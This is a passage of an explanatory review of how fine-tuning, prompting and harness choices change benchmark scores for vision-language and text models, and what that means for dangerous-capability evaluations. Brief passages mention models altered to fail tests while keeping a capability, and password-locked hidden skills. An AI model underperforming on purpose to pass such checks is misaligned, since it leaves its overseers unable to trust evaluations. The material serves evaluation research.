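| Full fine-tuning | 58.3 | 86.1 | 58.9 | 33.3 |
| Soft mask | 59.5 | 87.0 | 59.2 | 34.8 |

The model scored 59.1 on GQA after a hard mask switched off only 0.05% of its weights. Zhang and colleagues describe mask fine-tuning as uncovering pathways already in the model, without adding knowledge.

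Much of the improvement on some of these benchmarks must come from learning the answer format. Before instruction tuning, the model scored 3.2% on ScienceQA. The test is multiple-choice, so this is far worse than guessing and means that the model rarely gave a readable answer. POPE is more informative. It asks whether an object is in the picture, and a model that had only learned to write "yes" or "no" would stay near 50%.

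Even so, the POPE result doesn't show that the skill was there before training. Choosing which weights to switch off is itself a way to write information into a model, and the number of possible choices puts a limit on how much:

| What training chooses | Most information it can add |
| --- | --- |
| 50 of 5,000 random copies | About 400 bits |
| The values of 100 parameters, at 32 bits each | 3,200 bits |
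| Which 0.05% of 300 million weights to switch off | About 1.9 million bits |

The soft mask can store far more information because it has a trainable number for each weight it covers. Its success shows that shrinking weights can do the job of fine-tuning, but the mask may still have taught the model the skill. A useful control would be to train the same mask on a model with random weights. If that model also did well on POPE, the skill must have come from the mask.

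### Skills that appear during training and then fade

All of these tests compare a model before and after training. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) also tested models repeatedly during training. They fine-tuned six CLIP-type models, which match images with text but don't write answers, and tested two skills: matching a picture to a name, and matching it to a description without the name, such as "a bird with" a list of features.

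In one run, a model was trained on pictures of birds labelled only with their names. Its accuracy at matching descriptions to birds it had not trained on rose from about 13.9% to a peak of between 15.6% and 17.7%. This gain had almost disappeared by the checkpoint that was best at naming the training birds. With a training method that kept names and features separate and sometimes left out the name, description matching peaked after about 20 passes through the data, while naming peaked after 60. An evaluator who kept only the later checkpoint would have missed much of what the model had learned.

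Adding descriptions to the training text didn't reliably help. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, training on names and features in one sentence raised median naming accuracy from 79.7% to 85.8% but lowered accuracy on descriptions without names from 29.9% to 28.1%. Bird models tested on names and features together could mostly ignore the features because the name was enough. Replacing the name lowered their scores by 73 to 91 points, while replacing the features lowered them by only about 1 to 11.

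Onda and colleagues conclude that a weak final score doesn't show that a model never learned a skill. In *Do You See Me* (2025), fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on visual perception tasks only from 40.91% to 51.75%. The paper takes this as a sign of fundamental limits, but scores on different tasks may have peaked at different times.

The peak scores are probably somewhat too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Onda and colleagues also say that a model has "acquired" a skill whenever its score rises above where it started. Training that revealed an existing skill would raise the score too, so their results show when a skill becomes visible but not whether training taught it.

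### Revealing and teaching as a matter of degree

One response to these difficulties is that no sharp line separates revealing a skill from teaching it. A model may have most of the components of a skill and lack one, or have all of them and rarely combine them. In an experiment that supports this view, Donoway and colleagues taught text models a skill such as multiplication in one notation before training them on the target task. This reduced the information that the target task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the models' pattern of learning on that task changed from that of a new skill to that of an existing one. The same fine-tuning can therefore teach a skill to one model and reveal it in another, with many cases in between.

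Even if revealing a skill and teaching it differ only in degree, the difference can still be large and measurable. *Bits That Count* found that text models need orders of magnitude less information to show a skill they already have than to learn one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to reveal an existing skill. An evaluator could report how many examples or bits a model needed to reach a given score, without deciding whether the skill was "really" there. That figure depends on the training method, so it can be compared between models only if the evaluator trains them all the same way.

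## How rankings change when every model is fine-tuned first

An evaluator can also give every model the same training and then rank the models by their scores. The ranking may differ from the one before training, just as rankings can change when someone redraws the markers in an image or tailors the prompt to each model. The argument for ranking models after fine-tuning is that some have already had more training than others on tasks like those in the benchmark.

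### Unequal practice without a leak

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text, rewrite other text as questions, or pick the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. This isn't leakage, because none of it puts test questions into the training data. The researchers regard such practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that they distort comparisons between models.

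VLMs also differ in how much they have trained on data similar to a benchmark's. *On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions* (2025) notes that InternVL2 and LLaVA trained on ScienceQA, while InstructBLIP did not. If the developers used only the training split, no test questions leaked, but InstructBLIP still had less practice. *On the Performance of Multimodal Language Models* (2023) reports that the top three models on the LLaVA VQA benchmark had all trained on the related LLaVA-150K data. The paper attributes their lead to this training, though it didn't test that explanation by training the other models on the same data.

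### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 text models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They compared models trained before and after November 2023 because developers began reporting practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining around then.

A fair comparison has to allow for the amount of computation that went into each model. The researchers estimate this as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the two cost about the same to train despite their different sizes. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

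A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy and r is the chance level.
- C is the training compute, and c is the point on the log scale where models start to beat chance. Below it, the first term is zero.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log compute.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute.
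- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The estimate of θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models for three passes on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and θ fell to nearly zero. Accuracy still rose with compute, so the training had not pushed every model to the same score.

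The estimate of newer models' remaining lead is more precise for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a related regression, the lead was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2), so the 95% interval for GSM8K runs from about −6 to +6 points. Most of the original 19-point lead is gone, but newer models could still be a few points better at maths for other reasons.

The fine-tuning settings might also have favoured the older models. Several newer models got worse when fine-tuned at the usual learning rate, so the researchers lowered it for them. As a check, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates on MMLU and kept the older models' learning rates the same. The newer models' estimated lead moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

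### Creating the advantage and removing it

Fine-tuning every model before comparing them assumes that the gains from training on task data eventually level off. Otherwise, models that had already trained on such data would stay ahead however much more training all the models received. To test this assumption, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals on the task data, and the gap disappeared.

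They also gave newer models an advantage by changing the question format. ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. Switching MMLU to the cloze format removed their lead there.

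Memorizing the test questions would probably have helped in both formats, so these results suggest that the new lead came from practice with multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on the MMLU training data also removed that lead on ARC and HellaSwag. The training data therefore doesn't have to resemble the test questions closely, as long as it gives the model practice at the same task.

The training data does have to be close enough to the benchmark, though. The same fine-tuning also reduced newer models' lead on five newer benchmarks, but by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead that remained after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

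Among the 56 models, fine-tuning changed a model's rank on GSM8K by 7.7 places on average and by as many as 21. On MMLU, the average change was 4.8 places and the largest was 16.

### Agreement between benchmarks

A change in ranking is an improvement only if the new ranking is more useful. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) judged this by whether different benchmarks agree on which models are better. In train-before-test, the evaluator fine-tunes every model on a benchmark's training data, then scores it on that benchmark's test questions. In the notation used for the gaps, direct evaluation ranks models by S(M, p) and train-before-test ranks them by S(M', p).

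They fine-tuned 61 text models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They trained each one with LoRA for five passes at three learning rates and used a validation set to choose which version to keep. For instruction-tuned models, they also used the validation set to choose whether to apply the chat format, so the procedure includes a very small prompt search.

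Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. For every pair of models, the evaluator checks whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, two pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so Kendall's τ is (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

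| Measure | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models in the same order | 76% | 88% |
| Average τ of NQ-Open with the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| τ between the two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. Two benchmarks ranked about 440 of these pairs in opposite orders under direct evaluation and about 220 after fine-tuning. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Both exceptions involve Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. Its τ with CommonsenseQA fell from 0.72 to 0.59, although both are tests of common sense.

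To check whether the agreement comes from fine-tuning rather than from the original models, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text from 2025 that it couldn't have seen. For base models, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. That is good evidence that train-before-test picks up something already present in base models. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51, which the researchers attribute to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

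### Size, missing benchmarks and cost

Much of the agreement between rankings may reflect model size. A single factor accounts for 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, up from 70% before, and that factor rises with training compute. The largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and benchmarks will easily rank such a pair the same way. The 88% is therefore a weaker guide to how reliably the method separates two models of similar size, which people more often have to choose between.

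Every model had at most 14 billion parameters and was released before 2025, so we can't tell from these results how fine-tuning would affect larger models. They may have had so much practice already that fine-tuning would change little, or they may respond differently.

The choice of benchmarks probably also favours the method. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks because more than 20% of the models, most of them very small, did not improve after fine-tuning. They dropped another because its rankings under direct evaluation conflicted with those of nearly all the others, and seven more that require longer written answers. Most of the remaining 24 are multiple-choice tests. The improvement in τ is therefore an estimate for benchmarks where fine-tuning usually works.

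Another obstacle to fine-tuning every model is the computing time it takes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to fine-tune their models and about 400 to evaluate them. Zhang and colleagues reply that an evaluator would need fewer benchmarks, because the rankings carry over from one to another. That doesn't help someone who wants to know how a model does on one particular task. Many benchmarks also come without training data, and some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models.

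### Training on the test questions without their answers

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose a version that needs no training split. Test-time reinforcement learning alignment (TTRA) has two stages:

1. The model practises on one labelled example with reinforcement learning, which teaches it what kind of answer the task calls for.
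2. The model writes 32 answers to each test question. The most common answer stands in for the correct one, and every reply that matches it earns a reward.

The second stage uses the test questions but not their answers. To check whether this inflates scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and compared their scores on that half with their scores on the other. The two scores were nearly equal for every model they tried.

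TTRA also made rankings more consistent, raising the correlation between models' scores on GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. In a test with a small Qwen model, TTRA took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while the original method's supervised fine-tuning on large maths datasets took 32 times as long.

Wang and Heckel argue against supervised fine-tuning on the grounds that the result depends on the training data. They fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16%. With TTRA, changing the single labelled example moved accuracy by less than 1%. The comparison is uneven because a new source of data is a much bigger change than a new example from the same benchmark. Train-before-test also gives all models the same data, so a poor dataset would alter the ranking only if it hurt some models more than others, which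 an experiment with one model can't test.

In published scores, variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning led the base model by 27 points on average. After TTRA, the lead almost vanished, although the DeepSeek-R1-Distill version, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task. Another reading is that TTRA gave the base model much the same kind of training that several of the variants had received, and that this training taught all of them something beyond familiarity.

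Majority voting rewards the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. When Wang and Heckel skipped the labelled example for one small model on a benchmark of medical diagnoses, the model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies. On MathQA, they had to rotate the answer options to keep models from settling on one letter. Majority voting also doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where correct answers rarely match word for word.

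This weakness could matter more for VLMs. Wu and Latecki's models tended to answer "same" or "different" regardless of what the picture showed, and a majority vote could strengthen this bias.

### What could differ for vision-language models

All of these studies used text models, and nobody appears to have published a replication of train-before-test on VLMs. The closest experiment is a small one by He, Jang and Chowdhury (2025), in *Mordal*, a study of how to choose the parts of a VLM. They combined two vision encoders with two language models, trained all four combinations on the same general data, and then fine-tuned each on three benchmarks. The table gives accuracy before and after this last step:

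| Encoder and language model | GQA | ChartQA | ScienceQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP and Vicuna | 66.4 / 67.4 | 18.4 / 26.3 | 68.5 / 70.2 |
| CLIP and Vicuna | 61.5 / 62.8 | 18.2 / 24.4 | 70.4 / 71.3 |
| SigLIP and Llama 3 | 56.4 / 58.7 | 13.4 / 23.2 | 78.5 / 81.5 |
| CLIP and Llama 3 | 55.8 / 56.5 | 13.3 / 22.9 | 75.7 / 78.1 |

Fine-tuning left the order of the four models unchanged on every benchmark, so the benchmarks disagree as much as they did before. Only one of the six pairs of models is in the same order on GQA and ScienceQA, so τ is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67 both before and after fine-tuning. The difference in score between the best and worst models shrank from 5.1 points to 3.4 on ChartQA but grew slightly on GQA and ScienceQA.

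This doesn't contradict the results for text models. The four VLMs had the same visual training, so fine-tuning had little unequal practice with images to remove. The experiment does suggest that differences due to the pretrained parts can survive fine-tuning. He et al. go further and say that these parts set a limit on performance, but a single fine-tuning run per model and benchmark isn't enough to establish that.

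Because a VLM combines a language model with an image encoder, a single factor is also less likely to determine how all models rank. He and colleagues compared more combinations without the extra fine-tuning. On the science diagrams of AI2D, changing the language model moved accuracy by up to 15 points, while changing the encoder moved it by at most 4. On VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, Vicuna scored 44.8% with one encoder and 30.7% with another. A VLM with a strong language model and a weak encoder could therefore lead on AI2D and trail on VizWiz, even after equal fine-tuning on both.

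An evaluator of VLMs must also decide which parts to train. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, gave nine VLMs identical training to control simulated robot arms. They repeated it for three of the models with the vision encoder frozen. Calvin scores are the average number of tasks completed out of five, and Simpler scores are success rates:

| Model | Calvin, all parts trained | Calvin, encoder frozen | Simpler, all parts trained | Simpler, encoder frozen |
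| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3% | 13.3% |

PaliGemma ranked first on Simpler when its vision encoder was trained and last when the encoder was frozen. Its score fell by 42 points, far more than the standard error of about 5 points for a score based on 96 trials. Both versions of the experiment treat the models equally, yet they produce different winners. However, robot control is very different from answering questions about pictures, and in *Hidden in plain sight* the language model usually benefited most from training, so freezing the encoder may lower scores less on picture questions.

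Even after equal training, the robot benchmarks ranked the models differently. Across all nine VLMs, the published scores give a Kendall's τ of −0.50 between Calvin and Simpler, so the two benchmarks put only a quarter of model pairs in the same order. Noise in the Simpler scores could account for part of this. The models' scores on general visual questions correlated with their scores on Calvin, but showed no clear relation to their scores on Simpler or a third benchmark, Libero.

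Text models also all receive the same words, whereas VLMs can receive different amounts of detail from the same picture. Fine-tuning won't make up for detail that one model's encoder loses unless it changes what the encoder passes on. A replication would need to fine-tune VLMs with several different encoders on the same training splits, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trained too. If the rankings agreed across benchmarks in only one of those conditions, which parts are trained would matter as much as the shared data.

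## What the gaps mean for claims that a model can or cannot do something

Equal fine-tuning is one way to decide which model is better, but people also quote benchmark scores in support of other claims. Suppose a benchmark tests whether VLMs can spot defects in photographs of machine parts. A factory that will use an ordinary prompt needs to know how a model does as released. A company with engineers to spare may care more about what the model could do after some work. For a more dangerous task, a safety evaluator may want to show that a model can't do it at all. These claims need different evidence:

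| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The model does this as released | Scores with the prompts and settings that people normally use, and the spread between them |
| It could do this with effort | One high score on questions kept out of the prompt search and the training, with checks for shortcuts |
| It cannot do this | Low scores after a serious attempt to raise them, using methods that have worked on other models |
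| It is better than another model | Scores for both models after the same effort, with the uncertainty of the difference |

A score of 40% with the baseline prompt is evidence of how the model performs as released. People often cite such a score as evidence that the model cannot do the task, which is a much stronger claim.

### Why high scores are stronger evidence than low ones

Let B be everything that someone could try within a given budget, including prompts, changes to the image and training runs. If S(M, e) is the true accuracy of model M after attempt e, the model can reach a threshold t within that budget when

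max S(M, e) over all e in B ≥ t

An evaluator has time for only a subset E of these attempts, so the best score in E can't be higher than the best score in B. If the best score in E reaches t, the model can do the task, even if other attempts fail. If it falls short, an attempt outside E might still succeed. With Li and colleagues' hidden pictures, for example, no wording got any model above 11%, but shrinking the images took every model above 90%.

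A high score shows that a model can do something only if the score is valid. The best of many prompts may have scored well by luck, and a shortcut can raise accuracy without the skill being tested. Sometimes something other than the model produces the score. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes benchmarks, gives an extreme example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of puzzle games. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made, so any model using it would get a perfect score on them.

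Developers can also check a high score by testing the model on new questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test using flaws from the previous three months.

The weight of a low score depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed if the model had the ability. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model can reach the threshold with effort. Let d be the probability that the evaluator's method would get it there if so, and assume that a model without the ability never passes. After a failed attempt,

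P(can) = (1 − d)/(2 − d)

Suppose a model has a 50% probability of being able to do a task, and it then fails a test of that task. Let d be the probability that a model with the ability passes, and assume that a model without it always fails. If d is 0.2, as it might be for a single prompt, the failure lowers the probability that the model can do the task only to 44%. If d is 0.9, the failure lowers it to 9%.

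Evaluators can estimate d by testing their method on models known to have the skill. For example, they can count how often the method recovers the password-protected skills of the text models in *The Elicitation Game*. The estimate may not apply to VLMs, because a skill hidden on purpose could be easier or harder to recover than visual information that a VLM's language model doesn't use.

### Google DeepMind's account of dangerous-capability tests

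A mistaken "cannot" matters most when a developer relies on it to release a model without extra safeguards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind uses capability tests to decide whether a model needs them:

1. Researchers work out how someone could cause severe harm with a model, and set a capability threshold at which safeguards become necessary.
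2. They choose proxy tasks, since testing the harm itself may be unethical or too expensive. They can't watch an amateur build a bioweapon, for example, but they can test whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.
3. They try to elicit the model's best performance on these tasks.
4. If the model still does badly, the developer can make an "inability" safety case, which is a structured argument that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm.

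The elicitation step should find the score that "a motivated bad actor" could probably reach with fine-tuning, better prompts or more computing time per answer. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind give several reasons for this. Someone who steals or downloads the weights can easily remove safeguards by fine-tuning. Even without the weights, people may find better techniques after the release. In one case, researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, chain-of-thought prompting and other methods. Citing METR, Shah and colleagues add that active elicitation helps to check that nobody has altered the model to fail the test while keeping the capability.

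Shah and colleagues write that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough. A cautious developer could put in more effort than an attacker would, in both quality and amount. Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, but they leave open how much effort is right.

Tying the effort to an attacker's at least gives evaluators something to estimate, but they have to base the estimate on knowledge of attackers, which benchmark scores can't provide. The estimate also goes out of date, because a technique that takes an expert a month today may be a standard tool next year.

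Developers can't run these evaluations constantly, so they set a warning level below the threshold. The buffer between the two gives them time to prepare safeguards as models improve. The buffer needs to be larger if it also has to cover performance that evaluators failed to elicit, and developers can't know how much larger without an estimate of the remaining gap.

### What other evaluators do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises the checklist for its own experiments in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data out of development. They look for obvious, fixable failures, such as misused tools, and try the prompting techniques that could help. They report negative results as well as positive ones so colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

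AISI lists five techniques: better prompts, access to tools, picking the best of several answers, software that guides a model through repeated steps, and groups of models that criticise each other's work. None of these changes the model's weights, so an evaluator who used only them would learn nothing about the fine-tuning gap. Google DeepMind's definition, by contrast, explicitly includes fine-tuning.

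AISI also uses elicitation to model different kinds of attacker, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. This suggests a partial answer to when to stop elicitation. An evaluator could report one score for a person who only writes prompts, another for a team that can build tools around the model, and a third for a group that can retrain it. Each score would have its own budget, and readers could see which kinds of attacker reach the threshold.

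For two cybersecurity benchmarks, OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards it uses in its products. With those safeguards on, a refusal could be mistaken for an inability. The same can happen with questions about images, as when GPT-4o answered some of Ismithdeen and colleagues' questions with a safety disclaimer.

AISI lists cyber, autonomous systems and criminal misuse among the areas where it studies elicitation. Google DeepMind's examples of capability tests include multiple-choice questions, written answers, agents that carry out tasks, and trials in which people work with a model's help. None of these examples tests vision. Evaluators could use much of the same advice for VLMs, but they would need to add changes to the image, such as cropping, enlarging or shrinking it, or redrawing markers. A checklist written for text would omit these changes, including the only step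 that worked on the hidden pictures.

### A threshold of 65%

Suppose that a decision depends on whether a model reaches 65% on VLM-SubtleBench. Kim and colleagues' Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 59.4% with the baseline prompt and 69.5% after fine-tuning on 1,277 questions. Which score applies depends on what people will be able to do with the model:

| Who will use the model | Relevant score | Compared with 65% |
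| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone with the baseline prompt | 59.4% | Below |
| Someone who will search for a better prompt | Not measured | Unknown |
| Someone who can fine-tune on about 1,300 examples | 69.5% | Above |

A better prompt would have to raise the model's score by 5.6 points to reach the threshold. Kim and colleagues didn't search for one on this model, so we don't know whether, with a better prompt, it could pass without fine-tuning.

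Anyone can download this model's weights, and 1,277 labelled questions is a small training set. If the task were dangerous, an evaluator who followed Google DeepMind's definition would have to use the fine-tuned score and conclude that the model passes. It would not matter whether the training revealed the skill or taught it, because an attacker could run the same training. If people could use the model only through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, the prompted score would matter more, though the fine-tuned score would still apply to someone who stole the weights.

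A buffer can change the result again. Suppose the developer sets a warning level of 60%. The prompted score is only 0.6 points lower, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58.5% to 60.3%, so even the evaluator who ignores fine-tuning can't be confident that the model is below the warning level.

Which elicitation method an organization prefers depends on what happens if the model passes the threshold. A company selling an inspection tool would rather report 69.5%, while a developer that would have to add costly safeguards above 65% would rather report 59.4%. Both numbers are accurate, so the people who set the threshold should also choose the elicitation method before anyone sees the scores.

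### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

A recent dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the test setup can matter for the strongest models. The benchmark consists of games that the player has never seen and that come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. Each game uses a grid of up to 64×64 cells in 16 colours, and the player can press five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

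People see the grid as a coloured picture, but models normally receive each frame as structured text in which every cell is a whole number from 0 to 15, according to ARC Prize's documentation. The scores are therefore weak evidence about a model's vision encoder. Other developers' setups can differ. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that gives the model both a text grid and a rendered image.

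An ARC-AGI-3 score is also different from a share of correct answers. If a typical human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, then

Level score = (h/a)²

A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the human scores 25% on that level. A cap limits the credit for beating the human, later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. A model that finished every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline would score about 70%. One that matched the baseline on the first four levels of every five-level game, but never finished the fifth, would score 67%. The overall score therefore can't be used to tell whether a model took too many actions or failed to finish the games.

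ARC Prize now tests models in two "harnesses", the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it remembers between steps. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and summarises long histories, using features that the model's developer designed.

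OpenAI had argued for such features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official setup at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead of deleting it, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The published comparison combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

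ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported both setups for a stronger model, on games that developers could not see in advance:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so noise may explain some of the irregular pattern in the standard column, but it can hardly explain a gap of at least 36 points at all six levels. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level, so better elicitation doesn't have to use more computing time.

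ARC Prize's *Results* lists the successor, GPT-6.2, at 100% in November 2026, but doesn't say which setup produced that score.

GPT-6 Astra's score with the adapter is good evidence that the model can play these games. The setup gives it a better memory but no hints about the rules, unlike harnesses that people write for particular games. In ARC Prize's earlier tests, a custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to new games, and ARC Prize kept them off its official leaderboard.

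The same paper concluded that the format in which models received the games did not limit them, since Opus 4.6 could solve a game in that format with the right strategy. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the official setup did hold models back by discarding their reasoning. The scores below 1% that frontier models got in March 2026 are therefore evidence of how they performed in that setup, but much weaker evidence of what they were unable to do.

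It is less clear which score describes the model as released. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both keep the model's reasoning and summarise long conversations. For users of those products, the adapted setup is closer to normal use than the standard one. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both can be right, because OpenAI is arguing about what users get, while ARC Prize is trying to establish which model is better.

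Comparing scores from different setups gives the wrong answer to either question. *Results* lists GPT-5.6's score on the standard setup, 7.78%, in the same column as GPT-6's score with the adapter, 99.95%, which suggests an improvement of 92 points. On the standard setup alone, the improvement is 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* said that OpenAI had declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9% score. The headline overstates the harness's role, since the harness could not have played the games without the model, but readers did need to know which setup produced the score.

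Unlabelled setups also make it hard to rank models. In ARC Prize's list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.7%, about 2 points behind GPT-6.2. The list doesn't show whether the two models had similar memory features. Even if they did, a 2-point difference between single runs would be a poor basis for choosing between them.

### Objections to elicited scores

A fine-tuned score doesn't describe how the released model performs when someone types in a question, so a developer who advertises it as the model's normal performance is misleading people. Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. Peng and colleagues' training lowered a model's score on reading documents by 31 points. A fine-tuned score on one task and a default score on another may therefore not describe any single model that a person could use.

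This is a good reason to report default scores as well, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the model could do the task with effort. Performance that first requires elicitation also tends to become the default in later models. *ARC-AGI-3* cites chain-of-thought reasoning, which researchers first added to GPT-3 from outside and OpenAI later built into its o1 model. AISI considers elicitation experiments a promising way to forecast what future models will do.

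Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune closed models. This matters little if the question is what customers could do through the same interface, since customers can't fine-tune the model either. For that question, a thorough search over prompts and image changes is a reasonable test. But if the question also covers the developer's own staff or people who steal the model, outside evaluators lack the most important evidence, which is how the model performs after fine-tuning.

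Outside evaluators could give the developer a training set, keep the test questions to themselves, and score the model after the developer fine-tunes it. The developer then couldn't train on the test questions, but could still put little effort into the training. The evaluators could also fine-tune a similar open model and assume that the closed one would gain about as much. This gives only a rough estimate, because the gaps in published experiments range from below zero to more than 40 points.

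With the provider adapter, ARC Prize can pass GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning back to the model but can't read it. The standard harness lets evaluators see everything the model carries forward. A setup that gets the best performance may therefore make it harder for outsiders to check how the model achieved it.

The hardest objection to a claim that a model cannot do something is that more effort always elicits more capability. If Google DeepMind's team is right about this, nobody can ever prove such a claim. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes elicited hidden capabilities long after a model's release. Evaluators can still make a narrower claim that states how much elicitation they tried and when. For example, Marsili and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs of pictures didn't help their model. Training on 561,000 pairs did help, but the first finding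 remained true, and useful to anyone with only 5,000 pairs.

Plotting the score against the amount of effort helps, because if the curve is still rising, more effort would probably raise the score further. A flat curve does not rule out further gains, since they may appear only with far more data, as they did in that experiment.

A claim that a model could do a task means almost nothing if the effort allowed is unlimited. With enough training data, an evaluator may be teaching the model the task from scratch, and with enough custom software, the software may be performing the task instead of the model. Claims that a model could or couldn't do something therefore both need to state how much effort they assume.

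### What a report should state

A reader who knows only the final score can't tell which of the four claims it supports. These details make that possible:

| Part of the report | What to state |
| --- | --- |
| Setup | Model version, reasoning effort, tools, image size, and what the model keeps between steps |
| Prompts tried | The full text of each prompt, including the ones that failed |
| Choice of prompt | The rule for choosing it, the data used, and whether the search was repeated after training |
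| Spread | The lowest, average and highest score across prompts, for each model |
| Fine-tuning | The source and number of examples, the method, the parts trained, and the rule for stopping |
| Controls | Coverage before and after training, scores without the image, scores on a related dataset, and scores on unrelated abilities |
| Uncertainty | The number of questions and runs, and the standard error of each gap |

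Evaluators should write down several of these choices before they see any test scores, particularly the number of prompts, the selection rule and the training budget. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. Preregistration would make it harder for evaluators to keep searching until a model passes, or to stop early when a failure suits them.

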